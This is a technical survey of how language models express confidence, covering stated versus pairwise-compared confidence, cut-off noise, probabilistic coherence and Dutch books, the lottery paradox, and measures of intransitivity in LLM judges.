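Pairwise comparisons did worse than stated confidence ratings in an experiment on matching sets of film reviews by the same writer (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). GPT-5.2, reasoning at length, stated its confidence in each proposed match. In the other method, GPT-5-mini compared the matches in pairs over 15 rounds to sort them by plausibility.

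If the evaluator accepts matches from the top of each list for as long as 99 percent of them are right, ranking by stated confidence recovers 3.1 percent of all true matches and sorting recovers 0.7 percent. At 90 percent precision the figures are 8.7 and 3.6 percent, and at 80 percent they are 10.5 and 7.0 percent. The experiment can't show whether the method or the model caused the difference, because a much weaker model did the sorting. Lermen and colleagues conclude only that sorting adds little once a strong model has examined each match.

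The type of tournament may also have contributed. It pairs matches with similar ratings, so more of the comparisons in later rounds are between matches that are hard to tell apart. A judge with a threshold decides those by position or some other irrelevant feature. Shrivastava and colleagues used random pairing, which keeps many easy comparisons.

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model for both methods. Each of its 500 test cases has two pieces of evidence for a claim, which people had marked as equal or with one stronger. Qwen-3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters either stated a probability for each piece separately or compared the two directly. The score, which averages precision and recall over the three verdicts, was between 0.35 and 0.39 for separate probabilities and between 0.48 and 0.52 for direct comparison. Guessing would give 0.33, so the separate probabilities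 contained very little information about which evidence was stronger. These probabilities concern a claim, not the model's own answer, but the result supports the 2025 study. Comparison seems to help when the same model does both, but probably can't make up for a weaker model.

### Why stated confidence has so few values

Stated confidence is of limited use because models choose round values at the upper end of the scale. Shrivastava and colleagues cite their own 2023 finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the examples in 12 datasets, and describe 0.9 and 0.95 as typical defaults. If half of all answers share one value, at least a quarter of randomly chosen pairs are tied. The evaluator also can't select the most confident 30 percent, because lowering the cut-off past 0.9 adds half of the answers at once.

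In more recent work on search, stated confidence also clusters near the top of the scale. In *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested rerankers, which are models that sort search results by relevance. They asked Qwen2.5 models from 2024 to sort 100 passages and then state a confidence that reflected the quality of the ranking, such as the share of relevant passages in the top ten. Most stated values were above 0.8, well above the actual quality, and the 32-billion-parameter model did little better than the 7-billion one. The paper's sample output has a confidence of 0.85, which may have biased the answers towards that number if the prompt also contained it.

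Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the training text is part of the cause. People often write that they are "100% confident" and seldom that they are 83 percent sure, so a model has few examples to learn the difference between 85 and 90 percent from. The model may still represent finer differences internally, since the digit-averaging method described earlier can separate two answers for which it would write the same number.

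A model that states only a few distinct confidence values can still be well calibrated. One that always states 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Bunching ratings at a few values can also make a more accurate model look better calibrated. If two models always state 0.9, and one is right 85 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the gaps between their confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.30, even though they express confidence in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such differences in accuracy, for example by comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In comparisons of small and large models from the same family, the correction reversed which one looked better calibrated in up to 53 percent of cases,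 depending on the method. An evaluator should not choose between models of different accuracy on raw calibration scores alone.

### Confidence without a stated number

Repeated sampling gives finer confidence values without asking the model for a number. Guo and colleagues had each reranker produce one ranking at a temperature of 0 and 20 more at a temperature of 1, then measured what fraction of the first ranking's top ten passages also appeared in each sample's top ten. Averaged over the 20 samples, this overlap can take 201 values from 0 to 1. When rankings with similar overlap were grouped, the overlap for the Qwen models differed from the actual share of relevant passages by 0.16 to 0.17 on average. Its correlation with that share was between 0.42 and 0.45. Stated confidence did significantly worse.

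Agreement between samples can also be a misleading measure of confidence. If a model makes the same mistake 20 times, agreement is high even though the answer is wrong. When a search returns many relevant passages, the model may put different good ones on top each time, which lowers agreement even if the ranking is excellent.

Guo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to assess its own rankings in two ways. In one, it wrote a single number. In the other, it wrote a list of yes-or-no judgments on the relevance of its top passages, and the evaluator calculated the score from these judgments. Both scores correlated about equally with actual quality (0.56 for the number and 0.55 for the list), but the average calibration error was 0.39 for the number and 0.19 for the list. The evaluator could use either score to decide which rankings to check first, but the list would be much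 safer for a fixed cut-off because its values are closer to the actual quality.

Models can also express confidence in words. He et al. used seven grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and tested whether the grades keep their order. They described hypothetical cases, such as loan applications, by factors that each counted for or against an outcome. In each test pair, one case had every favourable factor of the other and at least one more, so its grade should be at least as high. This held for 87.6 percent of 7,680 pairs. The rate ranged from 80.8 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model on stock movements to 94.2 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model on common sense.

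The test is lenient because equal grades count as consistent. A model that answered "likely" every time would score 100 percent, and one that picked grades at random would score 57 percent. The figure also leaves out pairs in which each case has some advantage over the other. The right order is less clear in those pairs, and a model would probably be less consistent. The grades are wrong in about one pair in eight even when one case is plainly stronger, so they are adequate for rough sorting but not for fine distinctions.

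Applying a numerical cut-off to confidence expressed in words requires converting the words to numbers, and the choice of conversion can decide whether an answer is given. *IDEA* converts "likely" to 0.75 as the starting point for its full method and to 0.85 in a simplified version with fixed values. With a cut-off of 0.8, a system would withhold every "likely" answer under the first conversion and give every one under the second. The full method adjusts the values to fit each model's answers. With Qwen-3-32B, its average accuracy over five datasets was 78.6 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for fixed values. It is therefore better to fit the conversion to the model than to take it from a standard table.

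### What a cut-off does to a noisy number

A cut-off turns small differences in confidence into opposite decisions. Suppose a system answers only when its stated confidence is above 0.85, and that this confidence varies between calls, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A question with a mean confidence of 0.84 is 0.2 standard deviations below the cut-off, so the system answers it in 42 percent of calls. Two calls with that question lead to different decisions 49 percent of the time. A question with a mean confidence of 0.75 is two standard deviations below the cut-off, and the system answers it in only 2 percent of calls.

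Averaging several independent calls divides the noise by the square root of the number of calls. The table shows how often the average is above the cut-off.

| Mean confidence | One call | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.84 | 42% | 34% | 21% |
| 0.86 | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

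Four calls are enough to settle items 0.05 away from the cut-off. An item only 0.01 away would need 68 calls to bring the error rate below 5 percent. That is rarely worth the cost, and the extra calls seem to gain little, since answers at 0.84 and 0.86 are about equally likely to be right.

If the model rounds its confidence to the nearest 0.05 after the noise is added, the exact wording of the rule matters. For the item with a mean of 0.84, the rule "above 0.85" now requires a stated confidence of 0.90 or more, which happens in 24 percent of calls. The rule "at least 0.85" also accepts a stated 0.85 and is satisfied in 62 percent. This small difference in wording more than doubles the share of answers. Placing the cut-off between two values the model uses, for example at 0.875, avoids the ambiguity.

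### When the model applies the cut-off

An evaluator can also put the cut-off in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. It first measured the model's confidence, then gave the model the option to abstain, initially without a cut-off and later with one in the prompt.

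Without instructions, Gemma abstained half the time at a confidence of 38.6 percent and usually answered above that level. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual. If the abstention rate follows the usual logistic curve, the reported spread of 18 percentage points means that Gemma would still abstain about 27 percent of the time at a confidence of 57 percent. Gemma often answered when its confidence was below 50 percent, so a user can't assume that it answers only when it is probably right.

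When the instructions included a cut-off, Gemma abstained more as the cut-off rose and as its confidence fell, as it should. But it gave its confidence too little weight, with one extra point of confidence offsetting only about 0.66 points of the cut-off. If the cut-off rises from 50 to 70 percent, Gemma's confidence must rise by about 30 points, not 20, for it to be as likely to answer as before. Gemma was moderately cautious overall, and an evaluator who took the stated cut-off literally would misjudge which questions it answers.

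A result from one model is weak evidence, and it may not hold for confidence measured in another way, since Kim and Kang's tests showed that the figure depends strongly on how it is measured. A developer can check a system by collecting stated confidence in one set of calls and decisions to abstain in another, then plotting one against the other. If the decisions don't match the stated confidence, it is safer to record the number and apply the cut-off in software, which applies a threshold such as 0.85 the same way every time.

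### Choosing a procedure

Whether to ask for numbers or comparisons depends on the decision. If a system sends the least confident fifth of a batch to a reviewer, only the order matters, and comparisons can give a better order than single numbers. But comparisons take about 15 calls per question, and a new question needs a set of earlier ones to compare it with. A number is more practical for a system that handles one question at a time and must decide immediately.

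Averaging the confidence ratings from repeated calls is the simplest improvement. It helps only if the ratings vary between calls, so the temperature has to be above zero. It can also recover differences that rounding hides, because an item rated 0.85 in some calls and 0.90 in others gets an average between the two. It does not correct overconfidence. If a model states about 0.95 for answers that are right 70 percent of the time, the average will settle near 0.95. The evaluator should therefore use a sample with known answers to set the cut-off at the level where accuracy is high enough.

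A finer scale is easy to try but, as with ratings, it helps only if the model uses the extra values. Counting the distinct values in a hundred responses will show whether it does. Digit averaging avoids the problem where token probabilities are available.

The third option is to leave a band around the cut-off and have a person review the items in it. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a band from 0.80 to 0.90, the item with a mean of 0.84 gets an automatic answer in 12 percent of calls instead of 42 percent. Widening the band to 0.75–0.95 reduces this to 1 percent, and so does averaging four calls with the narrower band. The right width depends on the noise, which the evaluator can estimate by repeating the question for a few dozen items. The reviewer's workload depends on bunching. If a model states exactly 0.90 for half of its answers, a band that includes 0.90 sends at least half of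 the items to the reviewer.

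## Checking confidence against the laws of probability

An evaluator needs questions with known answers to test calibration, and for forecasts those answers may be years away. Coherence is easier to test, because the laws of probability determine whether answers to related questions are consistent, whatever the truth turns out to be.

### Four checks

| Claims | What coherence requires | Answers that fail |
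|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | The probabilities sum to 1 | 0.70 for rain tomorrow, 0.45 for no rain |
| A narrower event and a wider one | The narrower event is no likelier | 0.30 that a film scores at least 95 percent, 0.25 that it scores at least 90 |
| A partition, or set of outcomes of which exactly one will happen | The probabilities sum to 1 | 0.40 for a win, 0.40 for a draw, 0.35 for a loss |
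| Two descriptions of one event | The probabilities are equal | 0.60 that the home team wins, 0.50 that the visitors lose |

Testing only whether a claim and its negation sum to 1 can miss faults that a partition into more outcomes reveals. Suppose a model has coherent probabilities but rounds each one to the nearest 0.05. A claim and its negation still sum to 1, because one rounds up when the other rounds down (0.83 becomes 0.85 and 0.17 becomes 0.15). But if an election has twelve equally likely winners, each has a probability of 0.083, which rounds to 0.10, and the twelve answers sum to 1.20. A pull towards one half has a similar effect. If the model answers 0.8*p* + 0.1 when its underlying probability is *p*, every negation pair sums to 1, but a partition into three sums to 1.10.

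### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

A model that bets on incoherent probabilities could lose money whatever happens. Suppose the model uses its stated probability of a claim as the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If it gives 0.70 for rain and 0.45 for no rain, a trader can sell it both tickets for $1.15. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses $0.15 whatever the weather. If the two prices added up to $0.85, the trader would buy both tickets and make the same profit. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a *Dutch book*, the counterpart for probabilities of the money pump for preferences.

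In 1937 Bruno de Finetti published a theorem showing that a set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a model's answers allow no Dutch book, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. The four checks in the table are weaker. A model that gives 0.6 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.1 to both happening passes all of them, although by the laws of probability the probability of both must be at least 0.2.

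The size of the best Dutch book measures how incoherent the answers are. In the rain example, the trader makes $0.15 on two $1 tickets, or 0.075 per dollar staked. This figure, the *arbitrage profit*, also equals the smallest correction that restores coherence. Lowering both answers by 0.075 gives 0.625 and 0.375, and any other correction would move at least one answer by more than 0.075.

### Tests up to 2024

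Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and being cold. The models gave separate probabilities for each event, both events, either event, and one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

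P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B)

The errors followed a pattern psychologists have found in people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out close to zero, while sums with more added terms came out too high. This would happen if the models' answers were pulled towards one half. For example, if a model answered 0.8*p* + 0.1 in place of each probability *p*, the sum above would be 0.1 instead of 0. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, combine limited evidence with a prior centred on one half. The larger models had smaller errors, but none was coherent.

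In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasts from eight models. They counted a failure if the answers were at least as inconsistent as probabilities of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 percent of negation checks and 56 percent of checks that compared its forecasts for two descriptions of the same event.

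Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, but how strongly the two were related depended on the check. For the rule that P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B), incoherence correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Negation, the simplest check, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of even the strong correlations to better models being both more coherent and more accurate.

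### How much models differ, and how much the wording matters

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured arbitrage profit directly. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges. They asked these 14 questions in separate sessions for each of 100 cases.

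The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In a typical case, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have had to change by about 0.20 to make the set coherent. Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was between 0.197 and 0.216 for every model. The models still ranked similarly on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

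Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Irrelevant details raised its arbitrage profit up to tenfold. The largest increases came from a note in which the person asking guessed "around 70%" and from one expressing optimism about the stock, but even a remark about having had coffee raised it. If the guess pulled every answer towards 0.70, that would explain its effect, because the answers for a claim and its negation would then both tend to be too high. Telling the model to count the past returns in each range before answering also made it less coherent, but supplying the counts made it more coherent. Averaging five answers helped only a little because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs, so most of the incoherence was not random noise.

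Changing a question's language and format can shift a model's confidence as much as adding a stray remark. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gave small open models the same propositions as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, the probabilities for the two versions differed by 0.13 on average, and by more than 0.5 for 13 percent of propositions.

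Dragonevskiy also proves that learning to predict text can cause such gaps by itself. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it write informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim 0.80 after a formal question and 0.20 after an informal one. A trader can buy a bet on the claim at 0.20, sell it at 0.80 and keep 0.60 whether or not the claim is true. Both answers correctly predict the text that follows, so more text of the same kind would not close the gap. The proof doesn't establish that this is what happened in Qwen.

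### A model built to return probabilities

A newer kind of model returns a probability instead of text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared one such model, Jev, with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in September 2026. Their 160 items came from two public datasets, and exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For example, a hypothesis could follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither. For each label on each item, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 negation pairs. They measured Qwen's confidence both from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token and from the numbers it wrote when asked.

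| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a negation pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev was the most coherent on negation, but its error was still about five times what its variation between repeated calls would produce. It did worse on the partition, where the three probabilities summed to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities were 0.047 too high on average for single labels, and 0.043 too low for questions about whether "either" of the other two labels applied. These errors nearly cancel when added, as they would if something pulled the answers towards one half.

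The comparison reflects how the probabilities were measured as much as it reflects the models. Qwen's two sets of probabilities erred in opposite directions, and its stated probabilities were off less often than Jev's but by larger amounts. Two values, 0.05 and 0.95, made up 70 percent of the stated answers. When both probabilities in a pair take one of these values, their sum is either exactly 1 or far from it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that confidence scores bunched near 1.0 look more consistent than they are. A method with a wider spread of scores exposed violations of the rule for narrower and wider events in 31 percent of cases.

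Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models' confidence in nested events, partitions and redescribed events, using questions about the future and ten scenarios for each check. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B each question in a separate chat. For almost every combination of model and check, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book. A gap of 0.01 is enough for a Dutch book, so the high share does not by itself show large inconsistencies.

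### The lottery paradox

Applying a cut-off to incoherent probabilities can produce contradictory judgments. If a program used Qwen's first-token probabilities to accept every claim above 0.5 and reject the rest, it would reject both "the label is X" and "the label is not X" in 196 of the 480 pairs. With coherent probabilities and a cut-off of 0.5 or higher, a program never accepts both a claim and its negation, and when it accepts a claim, it also accepts whatever follows from that claim alone. However, it may still reject a claim that follows from several accepted claims together.

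The American philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that accepting every sufficiently probable claim can lead to a contradiction, a result that became known as the lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so a program that accepts every claim with a probability above 0.98 accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, yet the program also accepts that one will. The probabilities are coherent, so the contradiction comes entirely from the cut-off.

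A higher cut-off only requires a larger lottery, such as 201 tickets for a cut-off of 0.995. Lower cut-offs fail with very few alternatives. At 0.85, seven equally likely suspects are enough for the program to clear them all, although one is guilty. This resembles Luce's example of the cups of coffee, where steps too small to notice add up to a noticeable difference.

### Replies to the paradox

Kyburg's own reply was to accept each claim but not their conjunction. This works for a service that answers customers separately, because it can tell each of 100 ticket holders that their ticket will lose and be right 99 times. It works less well for a program that writes a report from its accepted claims, because the program has to draw conclusions from several claims together, which Kyburg did not allow.

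Other philosophers argue that high probability alone is never enough to accept a claim. They think the odds do not justify saying that a lottery ticket has lost, but a newspaper report of the winning number would. However, ordinary evidence also leaves some risk of error, and the risks add up over many claims. In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has good evidence for every statement in a book but writes in the preface that some of them are surely wrong. The statements and the preface cannot all be true, even though no lottery is involved.

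Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, from the 2010s, makes acceptance depend on the whole set of probabilities. Roughly, a claim is acceptable if learning anything compatible with it would leave it more likely than not. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails because learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 lowers its probability to one half. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes acceptance depend on how one divides the possibilities. If one considers only whether ticket 1 wins or loses, the same claim passes.

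Richard Jeffrey defended the last reply, which is to do without acceptance and keep the probabilities. This is usually the most practical choice for an automated system, and a theorem by Ernest Adams makes it workable. If a conclusion follows from several premises, the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. Ten premises at 0.98 each guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 0.80, and guaranteeing 0.95 requires the ten to average 0.995. For the 100 lottery tickets, the guarantee falls to zero. Dragonevskiy extends the bound to slightly incoherent probabilities by adding an allowance for each step of the argument. A program that has to use a cut-off can apply it to the guaranteed probability of the final conclusion instead of to each premise.

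### Asking related questions together

The easiest way to reduce incoherence is to put related questions in one conversation. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, to about the amount that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events that were less closely related logically made the answers less coherent. Filbry and colleagues found that within a single dialogue, violations fell to 10 percent of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. They conclude that these models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that persists between chats.

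The remedy does not work for every model. Jev's negation error was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent its ten questions about an item separately or in one request. The results also concern only coherence. If a model's answer of 0.70 for rain is already in its context, it may simply write 0.30 for no rain, which makes the pair coherent even if 0.70 was a bad estimate.

### Adjusting the answers

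An evaluator can also leave the prompts unchanged and move the answers to the nearest coherent set. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, this always lowers the total squared error of an incoherent set, whatever the outcome. For example, moving the probabilities of rain and no rain from 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.625 and 0.375 lowers the error from 0.2925 to 0.2813 if it rains, and from 0.7925 to 0.7813 if it doesn't.

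But the gain is small, and it applies only to the total. If it rains, the repair makes the forecast for rain worse (0.625 instead of 0.70) and improves only the forecast for no rain. The repair also doesn't guarantee that more answers will be on the right side of 0.5.

In two experiments, making a model's answers more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Dragonevskiy adjusted the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B to 206 pairs of related questions. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent for pairs of equivalent questions. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates questions related to the original one, gets answers from GPT-4o-mini, reconciles them and returns the adjusted answer to the original. Its forecasts became more coherent on the checks they used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become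 more coherent on other checks or more accurate.

Even the targeted check can fail. If a question and two successive rewordings get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, reconciling each with the next gives about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which still disagree. Repeating the procedure brings them closer, but every round needs more model calls.

### Training for coherence

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts and added a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from its answers to negated and reworded questions. In the first experiment, the median profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the facts alone. But accuracy on new facts was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.2 percent, and two of the four runs produced answers that were coherent but not accurate. One kind of failure was giving everything a probability of 0.5, and another was giving extreme probabilities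 that agreed with each other but not with the truth.

A second experiment also penalised the squared error of probabilities for claims with known answers. Over ten runs, the profit on negations fell to 0.0015, and accuracy was 84.8 percent, against 83.2 percent without either penalty. The standard deviation between runs was about three points, so this is not good evidence of a gain, but it does show that coherence need not reduce accuracy. The method was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell to 51.3 percent in one of four runs. These are one author's results on small models, though they agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that training on repaired comparisons made a judge more transitive without bringing its judgments closer to people's.

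It is less clear whether training for accuracy makes a model more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training on forecast outcomes reduced arbitrage violations, even though coherence was not a target. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, training on facts alone raised accuracy from 55.3 to 83.2 percent, but the median profit on negations also rose, from 0.237 to 0.282. A developer who trains a model for either property should measure both before and after training, along with the spread of the model's answers, because a model that always answers 0.5 will pass every negation check.

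## Counting intransitive judgments

Evaluators can test transitivity, like coherence, without knowing the right answers. The simplest test counts the sets of three items (triads) whose pairwise judgments don't fit any ordering. The result depends on how the evaluator treats ties, how many items there are and how close they are in quality, so two published rates of intransitivity rarely measure the same thing.

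### Kendall's coefficient

The British statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the standard measure for forced choices in 1940. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend it as a check to run on a language model before relying on its rankings. It needs one verdict for every pair, and the only input is each item's number of wins:

circular triads = C(n, 3) − sum of C(wins, 2)

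A circular triad is a strict cycle among three items, and *n* items form C(*n*, 3) triads. In each transitive triad, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with *w* wins does this in C(*w*, 2) = *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triads, so summing over all items counts every transitive triad once. Subtracting that sum from C(*n*, 3) gives the number of circular triads.

Suppose a judge compares five summaries. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The wins are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. There are 10 triads, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, which leaves 2 cycles.

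The coefficient of consistency is 1 − d/m, where d is the number of circular triads and m is the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items n and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. The coefficient is 1 when the judgments contain no cycles. Five items allow at most 5 circular triads, so a judge with 2 has a coefficient of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The coefficient doesn't show how many verdicts are wrong. Here both cycles, B–C–E and B–D–E, come from E's win over B. Reversing that one verdict out of ten gives the order A, B, C, D, E and a coefficient of 1. A single mistake between neighbours in an otherwise correct set doesn't lower the coefficient. If the judge's only mistake were to prefer C to B, its verdicts would fit the order A, C, B, D, E.

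### Chance rates and ties

The three forced choices in a triad have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triads on average. With five items, this gives an average of 2.5 cycles and a coefficient of 0.5, so the 0.6 in the example is barely above the chance level. With 30 items, coin tosses would give a coefficient of about 0.09.

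If the judge can also declare a tie, there are 27 possible patterns, and 14 of them fit no ordering. The number of ties in a triad determines which kind of violation is possible:

| Ties in the triad | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit no ordering | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Strict cycle |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | Mixed violation |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Intransitive tie |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | None |

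The chance rate now depends on how often the judge declares a tie. A judge answering at random would violate transitivity in 33 percent of triads if it declared ties in 10 percent of pairs, in 59 percent if it tied 60 percent, and in 26 percent if it tied 90 percent. A single total is therefore hard to interpret. It is better to report strict cycles as a share of triads without ties, where the chance rate is always 25 percent, and mixed violations as a share of triads with one tie, where it is always 50 percent.

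Kendall's coefficient also needs a new maximum when ties are allowed. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that with four items, at most two of the four triads can be inconsistent in forced choices, but all four can be with ties. This happens when A beats B, C beats D and every other pair ties. The coefficient would then be −1 if it were calculated with the old maximum of 2.

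The three kinds of violation are worth reporting separately, mainly because they have different causes. Of the three, a constant threshold can produce only intransitive ties. A combined rate can also rise when a judge improves. For example, a judge that ties every pair has no violations, but it produces intransitive ties as soon as it begins to distinguish the items that differ most.

### Triads and larger sets

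Some studies, such as Wang and colleagues' *TrustJudge*, report the share of sets of more than three items that contain at least one violation. This share grows quickly with set size. A judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triads, 62.5 percent of sets of four, 88 percent of sets of five and over 99.9 percent of sets of eight.

Rates per triad and rates per set cannot be converted exactly into each other, because the conversion depends on how the violations cluster. For example, 100 sets of five items contain 1,000 triads. If every set has one cycle, 10 percent of triads and 100 percent of sets are intransitive. If 20 sets have the maximum of five cycles and the other 80 have none, 10 percent of triads are still intransitive, but only 20 percent of sets are. Readers can calculate either rate if a study reports the number of cycles in each set.

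### Hard and soft violations

Counting verdicts ignores how strongly the judge preferred the winner, so Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used two measures based on token probabilities. For each AlpacaEval instruction, their judges compared the outputs of three models in pairs, in both orders and with two calls per order.

For the hard measure, they averaged the probabilities over the calls. An average above 0.525 counts as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss, and anything between as a tie. The hard rate is the share of instructions on which the three outcomes violate transitivity in any of the three ways.

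Under the hard measure, a judge that should prefer A to C but gives A a probability of 0.49 can count the same as one that gives it 0. The soft measure uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each probability from the other two. A win probability *p* implies a difference in latent scores of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the difference between A and C should equal the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. For example, GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave its own outputs a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus's. The model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude at a rate of 0.68, but the observed rate was 0.72. These rates don't violate any ordering, but no single set of scores fits all three. For each instruction, the soft measure averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities over the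 three pairs. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities agree.

The exponent in the printed formula is missing a minus sign, which anyone implementing the measure should add. Without it, the formula gives B's chance of beating A instead of A's chance of beating B. The published values fit the corrected formula, since GPT-4-Turbo's are lowest where the models are furthest apart.

Xu and colleagues chose one group of three models for each of four combinations of large and small gaps in quality. The judges were two OpenAI models from 2023, so the rates don't indicate how current judges perform. The table gives the hard rate with and without the tie band from 0.475 to 0.525.

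| Gaps in quality | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

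For GPT-4-Turbo, violations were most common when all three models were close in performance, as expected if the judge has a threshold. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was high regardless of the gap. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the outputs apart and mostly chose by position. On over 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order of the outputs reversed at least one of its three preferences.

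Most of these violations depend on the tie band. Without it, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate falls to 2 percent or less, lower than GPT-4-Turbo's in two of the four rows. Settling ties by coin toss would leave at least a quarter of the violations, but removing the band leaves at most a tenth. GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-even averages must therefore contain some consistent order. That order could come from a weak ability to judge quality or, as Xu and colleagues suspect, from another fixed bias, such as a preference for longer outputs.

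GPT-3.5-Turbo still does badly on the soft measure, scoring about 0.26 compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. Position bias may explain this too. As written, the formula compares the probabilities before averaging over the two orders. If a judge gives 0.99 to whichever output comes first, and the pairs are A–B, B–C and A–C, the Bradley–Terry prediction for A against B is 0.50, while the judge's own probability is 0.99. After averaging over both orders, all three preferences are 0.50 and perfectly transitive.

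GPT-4-Turbo's violations also came almost entirely from instructions where position mattered. With three close models, it violated transitivity on 68 of the 805 instructions. All three preferences stayed on the same side in both orders on 217 instructions, and only one violation was in this group. When the judge reasoned before answering, the group grew to 301 instructions, but total violations rose from 68 to 153. Without the tie band, they rose from 23 to 47. As in the tests by Liu and colleagues, reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order and less transitive.

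### The fewest verdicts to change

In the example with five summaries, one verdict caused two cycles. Instead of counting cycles, a study can count the verdicts in a *minimum feedback arc set*, the smallest set of verdicts that an evaluator would have to reverse for all the verdicts to fit one ordering. In the example, this set contains only E's win over B. Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation when there are many items, so large studies use approximations, which can overstate the set's size.

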